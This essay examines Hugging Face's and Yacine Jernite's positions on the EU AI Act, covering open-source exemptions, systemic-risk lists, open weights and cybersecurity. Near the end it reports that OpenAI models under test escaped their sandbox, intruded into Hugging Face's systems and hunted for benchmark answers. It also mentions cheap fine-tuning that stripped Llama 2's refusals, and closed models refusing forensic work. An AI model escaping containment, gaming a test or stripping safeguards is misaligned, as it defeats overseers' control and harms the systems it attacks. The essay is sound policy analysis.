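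The consequences would be tolerable, since BigScience had already published much of what the technical documentation must include. But the exemption is easier to get for a poorly documented model without restrictions than for a well-documented one whose developers tried to prevent harmful uses. Alibaba, for example, releases many Qwen models under Apache 2.0, which satisfies the licence condition, but discloses very little about their data.

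### Comments on the Code of Practice

The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, which providers can sign to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote it in several drafts, and Hugging Face commented during the drafting. Jernite posted the comments on the first draft in Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), based on a submission they had written with their colleague Bruna Trevelin. Jernite's post announcing the comments also credits Lucie-Aimée Kaffee.

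Jernite approved of the transparency measures overall but wanted more of the information to be public. The draft would have sent several categories of information only to the AI Office, although companies building on a model and outside researchers also needed them. On copyright, Jernite objected to making every developer write its own policy, because small groups can't pay lawyers to do this as large companies can, and rights-holders would face a different complaints procedure at each developer. Jernite preferred common guidance on what an acceptable policy contains. The drafters could meet this objection only in part, because the Act itself requires each provider to have a policy.

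Kaffee alone posted Hugging Face's comments on the third draft, *EU AI Act* (2025), so they give the company's view and Jernite did not sign them. By then the drafters had exempted open models without systemic risk from the documentation form, which the company welcomed because some of the requirements had been redundant. It criticised the draft for requiring less disclosure from developers of other models. Companies building on a model would no longer learn the composition of its training data, which they need to check whether a test is contaminated. Only authorities would see information on energy use and the handling of personal data. The company was more positive about copyright, since the draft relied on EU processes to settle which machine-readable objections count, but it found the exemptions for small firms less clear than before.

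The Open Source Initiative, in *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, reported that problems in the first draft would have made compliance impossible for open-source projects. A commenter there noted that the third draft had made acceptable use policies optional. A mandatory policy could have forced developers to add restrictions to their licences and so lose the exemption. Under the final copyright chapter, an open developer can warn against infringing uses in the model card and leave the licence unchanged. Signatories must also use proportionate safeguards to stop a model from reproducing protected text, although anyone who has the weights may be able to remove those safeguards.

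### More disclosure for everyone, less paperwork for open models

Hugging Face asks for more disclosure while supporting exemptions for open models. It argues that a developer who has published a model and its documentation gains nothing by filing the same facts privately with an office in Brussels. The two positions are compatible as long as the exemption replaces private filing with public disclosure. This also fits Jernite's statement that openness should not release anyone from requirements.

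The Act requires only part of that exchange. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on use. It does not have to complete the documentation form, which also covers the training process, computing resources and energy consumption, so it can withhold those details from both the public and the AI Office. In March 2025 the company complained that only authorities would see closed developers' energy figures, but exempt open developers do not have to give theirs to anyone. A better rule would tie the exemption to publishing the documentation, which would add almost no work for a project like BigScience.

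Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse (2024) make a broader version of this criticism in *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI*. They assessed more than 45 generative systems on 14 dimensions of openness, from training data to licensing. Many systems that developers called open source were open-weight at best, and many developers withheld information about their data. If a law rewards the label, companies have a reason to release the weights, claim the benefits of openness and keep everything else hidden. In *Open Source and AI*, inno3 similarly criticises the Act's definition for guaranteeing neither access to training data nor the practical ability to rebuild a model. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse recommend judging openness as a matter of degree across many components, instead of by the licence alone.

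The guidelines have since resolved part of the objection. Llama's licence restricts use, so the Hugging Face guide lists a Llama model as an example of one that is not exempt, and the fully open OLMo 2 as an example of one that is. Supporters of the exemption can also reply that it is small and that it leaves in place the training data summary, the one duty aimed at what these companies hide. But if the summaries are vague, a company can get the exemption for an open-weight model whose data no outsider can examine, as Liesenfeld and Dingemanse feared.

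### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. By then an amending law, the AI Omnibus, had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, as the European Commission reports in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Omnibus also banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Both changes concern finished systems, not the open-source exemption for models.

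The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish trade site TIC's en la Web, reports more than 30 recipients. One set of questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Another concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to providers that had not joined voluntary talks with the AI Office or published training data summaries.

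A year after the duty began, some providers still had not published a summary of their training data. Some of these gaps are lawful, because providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. Hugging Face had published one for SmolLM3, which the 2025 guide presents as an example for others, but Hugging Face had unusually little to hide.

Published summaries may get little scrutiny. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Under a recital of the Act, the AI Office is to monitor whether providers have met their copyright and summary duties without assessing the training data work by work. The Office can therefore penalise a missing or plainly inadequate summary, but it is unlikely to check whether one novelist's book was in the data. Mätzler notes that the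 Office has opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel. An employee who knows what the company collected may expose a false summary sooner than an inspector would.

According to the Hugging Face guide, there was no known open-source model with systemic risk in August 2025, but only because the Act excludes models with certain licence restrictions from its open-source category. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. Hugging Face's earlier *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act*, which Jernite co-wrote, lists it among eight models estimated to exceed the threshold. Llama's licence has such restrictions, so the model does not count as open source under the Act.

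Models with freer licences had stayed below the threshold partly through efficient design. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so a similar model trained with roughly three times the computing would exceed the threshold. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions in August 2026, but the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies. The requests therefore do not show whether any open-source developer is now in that group.

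A developer in that position would have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attackers. Some of the measures in the Hugging Face guide, such as limiting access to vetted users or monitoring what people type, are hard to apply when anyone can download the weights.

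## The dispute over systemic risk and the safety of closed models

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but defines those risks only broadly. The Code of Practice had to specify which risks to look for, and its first draft, in November 2024, listed six. Jernite's main objection to the draft was to this list. In comments posted on the Hugging Face blog a month later, they called it too narrow at best, and at worst "a (partial) red herring" that would draw effort away from more likely harms.

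### Jernite's objection to the risk list

Jernite's example of a systemic failure is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to security software accidentally crashed computers at airports, hospitals and banks. Jernite expected general-purpose models to do large-scale harm in much the same way, because companies would deploy them too early or for unsuitable jobs. Companies might claim that a model can write secure code for critical systems, or summarise someone's history well enough to decide on their unemployment benefits. If thousands of organisations rely on the same few models, one ordinary fault can affect all of them. The draft list barely covered such failures.

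| Risk in the first draft | Jernite's view in December 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Remote, according to recent research | Kept |
| Loss of control | Speculative, with no clear definition or account of how it would happen | Kept |
| Large-scale persuasion and manipulation | Too dependent on context to measure or reduce in the model itself | Kept, as harmful manipulation |
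| Automated AI research | At most something that could worsen other risks | No longer a separate risk |
| Cyber offence | Based on specific harms, but hard to tie to measurable features of a model | Kept |
| Large-scale discrimination | The same | No longer on the mandatory list |

Jernite traced these priorities to the safety frameworks of the largest developers, in which each company names the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the precautions it will take. The Code is voluntary, so its drafters had reason to start with risks those companies were already willing to discuss. But the companies had also chosen the scenarios and the measurements, with little outside scrutiny of either. That is a good reason for someone else to check the list, but weak evidence that any particular risk is remote, since a company can be right about a danger it finds convenient to discuss.

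Their other complaint was about cost. When researchers agree on how to measure a risk, a small team can use shared tests and remedies, but otherwise each developer has to invent its own test and persuade a regulator that it is valid. A large company can pay staff to write a long report, informative or not, but a small open project can't. The Commission expected only 5 to 15 companies to have models with systemic risk, so the burden would fall on few developers. Hugging Face doubted that estimate in March 2025, because small teams were building state-of-the-art models on top of other people's open work.

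### The alternative list and independent research

Jernite proposed grouping risks by how the harm comes about. One group covers bad deployments in critical settings, such as an outage caused by faulty AI-generated code, or several public services whose models all fail the same people. Another covers information security, since training sets and chat logs full of personal data are targets for breaches and military intelligence gathering. The last covers abuse that AI makes much easier, such as hackers searching terabytes of stolen files for passwords and exploitable flaws.

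For each group, Jernite proposed research that could reduce the risk. For faulty code, they suggested formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. For abuse, they wanted benchmarks that measure both how well a model does its intended job and how much it would help an attacker, so that developers can see how much a safeguard impairs the intended use.

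They also wanted to shift the research to outside experts, perhaps coordinated by the AI Office's scientific panel, who would establish which risks are serious and what reduces them. Developers would give those experts timely information and apply the findings to their own models. Jernite thought much of the evidence could come from decisions that many models share, such as what data to include and where to deploy, because these usually affect risk more than a small gain on a benchmark does.

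This would spare small developers duplicated work, and companies with products to sell would no longer choose the questions. But it relies on companies handing over information that most of them keep to themselves, and it would be slow. It also doesn't clearly cover accidents inside a laboratory, before anyone has deployed the model or tried to abuse it.

### What the final Code kept

By the third draft, in March 2025, the mandatory list had shrunk to four risks. Jernite did not sign Hugging Face's comments on that draft, which repeat much of the December argument. The company called cyber offence "by far the most concrete" of the four. It said there were plausible scenarios that developers can test for, and it expected collaboration to make the tests affordable.

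It argued that the other three should not be mandatory. On biological weapons, it quoted a study that found no immediate risk from current models. On harmful manipulation, it objected that developers could define "harmful" and "manipulation" themselves, even where their commercial interests conflicted with public health. It described loss of control as "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. As a compromise, it suggested moving the three to the optional list until the next review, two years later.

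The final Code kept all four risks. It defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The drafters moved some way towards Jernite on method. Signatories must also look for other risks, including those to public health and fundamental rights, and must give some independent evaluators access to their models. But the Code no longer requires every signatory to assess large-scale discrimination, one of the risks Jernite had thought better grounded.

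The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. Its European office objected to later drafts because they made assessing risks to fundamental rights optional. Jernite argues from evidence and from what small developers can afford. CDT's objection is based on the rights that the Act is supposed to protect, so it would hold even if every developer were large.

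### The case against releasing weights

If a closed developer learns that people are using its model to plan attacks, it can block the requests, ban the accounts or withdraw the model. Nobody can do this once people have downloaded a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries, adds that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards more easily and can run the model where nobody monitors its use. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish spent less than $200 on further training that stopped Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model from refusing most harmful requests.

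The irreversibility of releasing a model's weights is also a reason not to wait for scientific consensus, since a developer can delay a release but cannot undo it. Consensus usually forms around past incidents, and for a rare catastrophe the first convincing evidence might be the catastrophe itself. On this view, requiring developers to test for remote risks is reasonable even when the tests are poor, because the alternative is to learn about those risks only after releasing the weights.

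Hugging Face had answered parts of this case in a 2024 submission, with no named authors, to the US telecommunications agency NTIA. It argued that most risks of open-weight models resemble those of other software and depend on how people use them. In its view, open weights add to the danger mainly when an attacker needs further training that a paid interface doesn't offer, when software can easily recognise harmful content, and when the closed model's safeguards withstand simple tricks. If anyone can bypass a closed model's refusals, keeping its weights private prevents less harm.

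The submission described sexual images made without the subject's consent as the most serious and pressing new harm. It noted that the most concerning models are far smaller than those regulators proposed to cover, and that people with moderate resources could train them from scratch. This is a strong argument against relying on size thresholds, but a much weaker answer to the worry about catastrophic misuse, which is greatest when the safeguards on closed models work and attackers cannot build a capable model themselves.

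Hugging Face pointed out that a closed provider may hesitate to withdraw a model built into a profitable product. A sharing platform can attach warnings, restrict access or remove a model, and Hugging Face had limited the use of GPT-4chan, which tended to produce harassing text. It admitted that removal is harder once people share weights directly. A platform can therefore keep casual users from getting a dangerous model, but it can't take back copies that people already have.

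The submission's better suggestion was to make models less dangerous before release. BigCode left known malware out of the training data for StarCoder 2, its later code model, to make it harder to adapt for attacks. That protection remains in the published weights, although an attacker with a good collection of malware could train some of the missing knowledge back in.

In 2023 Jernite personally signed a broader defence of openness, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which has more than 1,800 signatories. It accepts that people can abuse open models but says the same of closed ones, and it calls the belief that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". CDT's president, Alexandra Reeve Givens, also signed, so she and Jernite share the view that public access and scrutiny make AI safer. The signatories disagreed about how developers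 should release open models, and the statement doesn't say whether any model is too dangerous to publish.

### Later evidence on biological weapons

The evidence on biological weapons has become less favourable to Jernite's position. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. This does not show that the models do help, and the companies whose influence Jernite had criticised ran most of the tests. Still, it is no longer fair to call the risk "remote" when developers cannot rule it out. The added safeguards also matter to the dispute over open weights, because many of them work only while the developer controls access.

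### Openness and cybersecurity

In April 2026 Margaret Mitchell, Jernite and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could rapidly find and patch software flaws. Their Hugging Face post, *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), attributes this ability to the whole system around the model. That system combined a great deal of computing power, training on software, tools built for finding flaws, speed and some autonomy. The three concluded that others could build comparable systems, and that smaller models might do similar work more cheaply if security experts designed the tools around them.

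Results from ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks based on real software flaws, suggest that they underrated the model. Willison (2026) quotes the scores in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. Every other combination of model and tools succeeded on fewer than 15. Good tools may narrow such gaps, but a defender with a much weaker model starts at a serious disadvantage.

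Mitchell, Jernite and Delangue make a more persuasive case for openness when they discuss who can repair software. Fixing a flaw involves finding it, confirming it, coordinating a response and distributing the repair. In closed software one company does all of this, while an open project can spread the work across many people. Keeping code secret also protects it less than it once did, because AI helps attackers work out what a finished program does without its source code. Attackers can use open models and tools too, but the three argue that defenders gain more if the alternative is that only a few rich organisations have them.

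They also advised against agents with nearly full autonomy, "due to the potential loss of control". They preferred agents with a fixed set of permitted actions and human approval for certain steps. This advice is hard to reconcile with the company's dismissal of loss of control in March 2025. A month earlier, Mitchell and three colleagues had argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* that people lose control as agents gain autonomy.

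The positions are compatible if the phrase has two meanings. It could mean that people give up control by letting an agent act without supervision, which is a design choice they can avoid. It could also mean that a model gets around limits people have set, which is the possibility that sounded like science fiction in 2025. Jernite's own objection in December 2024 was more careful. They said only that the idea lacked a clear definition and threat model "at this time".

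### The July 2026 intrusion

Three months after the post, several OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing them with ExploitGym (OpenAI, 2026). They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and switched off its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The models escaped the isolated test environment and searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers to the test.

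The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. The company's security team detected the intrusion with the help of AI and stopped it.

To reconstruct what had happened, the team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first used closed models through paid interfaces, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Forlini identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis, which would usually take days, took hours, and no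 stolen credentials left the company.

This is good evidence for one of the April post's main claims. A defender needed a capable model at short notice, closed providers would not allow theirs to be used, and an open-weight model did the job. The lesson Hugging Face drew was to have such a model ready before an attack, and it said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. The refusals also weren't purely the companies' choice. Platformer reports that the Trump administration had made limits on cyber capabilities a condition of releasing US models.

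Closed providers could also fix much of the problem. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* suggests that a provider could verify that the logs come from the defender's own systems and then grant narrow access for the investigation. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users after the incident. Such programmes would remove the refusals for organisations that enrol in advance, but would not help a small organisation that had never applied or one that cannot send sensitive logs to another company.

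The incident also counts against Hugging Face's dismissal of loss of control. Nobody told the models to attack another company, and OpenAI had set up an environment meant to prevent it. Forlini, citing Reuters, writes that OpenAI staff first saw signs of the escape on the weekend of 18 July, several days after the attack had ended. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, quotes Delangue as calling it "mind-blowing" that this all happened autonomously.

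The loss of control was limited. The models were working on the test they had been given, most of their actions failed, and Hugging Face stopped them. A Hugging Face engineer told Forlini that the agent had only simulated every destructive command it issued to the company's cloud systems. OpenAI could afterwards deactivate, encrypt and restrict access to the prototype, which would have been impossible if anyone had published the weights. None of this resembles a permanent escape from human control, but for several days OpenAI could not reliably direct its models, which is part of the Code's definition of loss of control.

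In 2025 Hugging Face discounted research on loss of control because much of it came from companies that profit when their models seem powerful. That objection doesn't apply to this incident, since much of the evidence came from Hugging Face's own logs. If the Code had made the risk optional until a review two years later, as the company proposed, the incident would have happened before that review. The April advice to restrict an agent to permitted actions is sensible, but the incident exposes a weakness in it, because these models found a way around the restrictions.

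Jernite can still argue that the cause was ordinary and preventable, since OpenAI ran capable models without their usual safeguards and did not monitor them well enough. This resembles the immature deployment they warned about in 2024, except that it happened during an internal test. Jernite does not appear to have commented publicly on the incident.

### Conflicts of interest

Large developers have a commercial interest in how regulators define risk. Warnings about extreme capabilities advertise their products, and they can afford expensive tests more easily than smaller rivals can. Large developers also control much of the evidence. Two weeks after the attack, Hugging Face had published a 23-page technical account, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original post. OpenAI promised a fuller report and asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how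 the models had behaved. This is close to the independent research Jernite proposed, except that OpenAI chose the researchers.

The same scrutiny applies to Hugging Face, because its business depends on open models and it benefits from a risk list that open developers can satisfy easily. It accepted only one of the mandatory risks, cyber offence, as concrete, and it recommends open tools for that risk. Delangue, who co-wrote the April post, said in OpenAI's announcement that the incident proved AI safety "will be solved in the open". The incident only partly supports that claim, since open tools helped with the investigation but did not help contain the models at OpenAI.

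Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI models run on, now has a stake in the dispute too. It can profit from open models without charging for them, because organisations that run the models themselves have to buy or rent chips. After the attack, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools. Platformer regards the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort against limits on open models. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue. Estrada (2026) attributes the price to Hugging Face's position at the centre of open-source AI.

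Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised to keep Hugging Face open and not to require developers to use Nvidia's technology, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control over a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). The purchase is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). The deal cannot have influenced the arguments Jernite made before it, but anything Jernite writes for Hugging Face about open models after it closes will also serve the interests of Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips.
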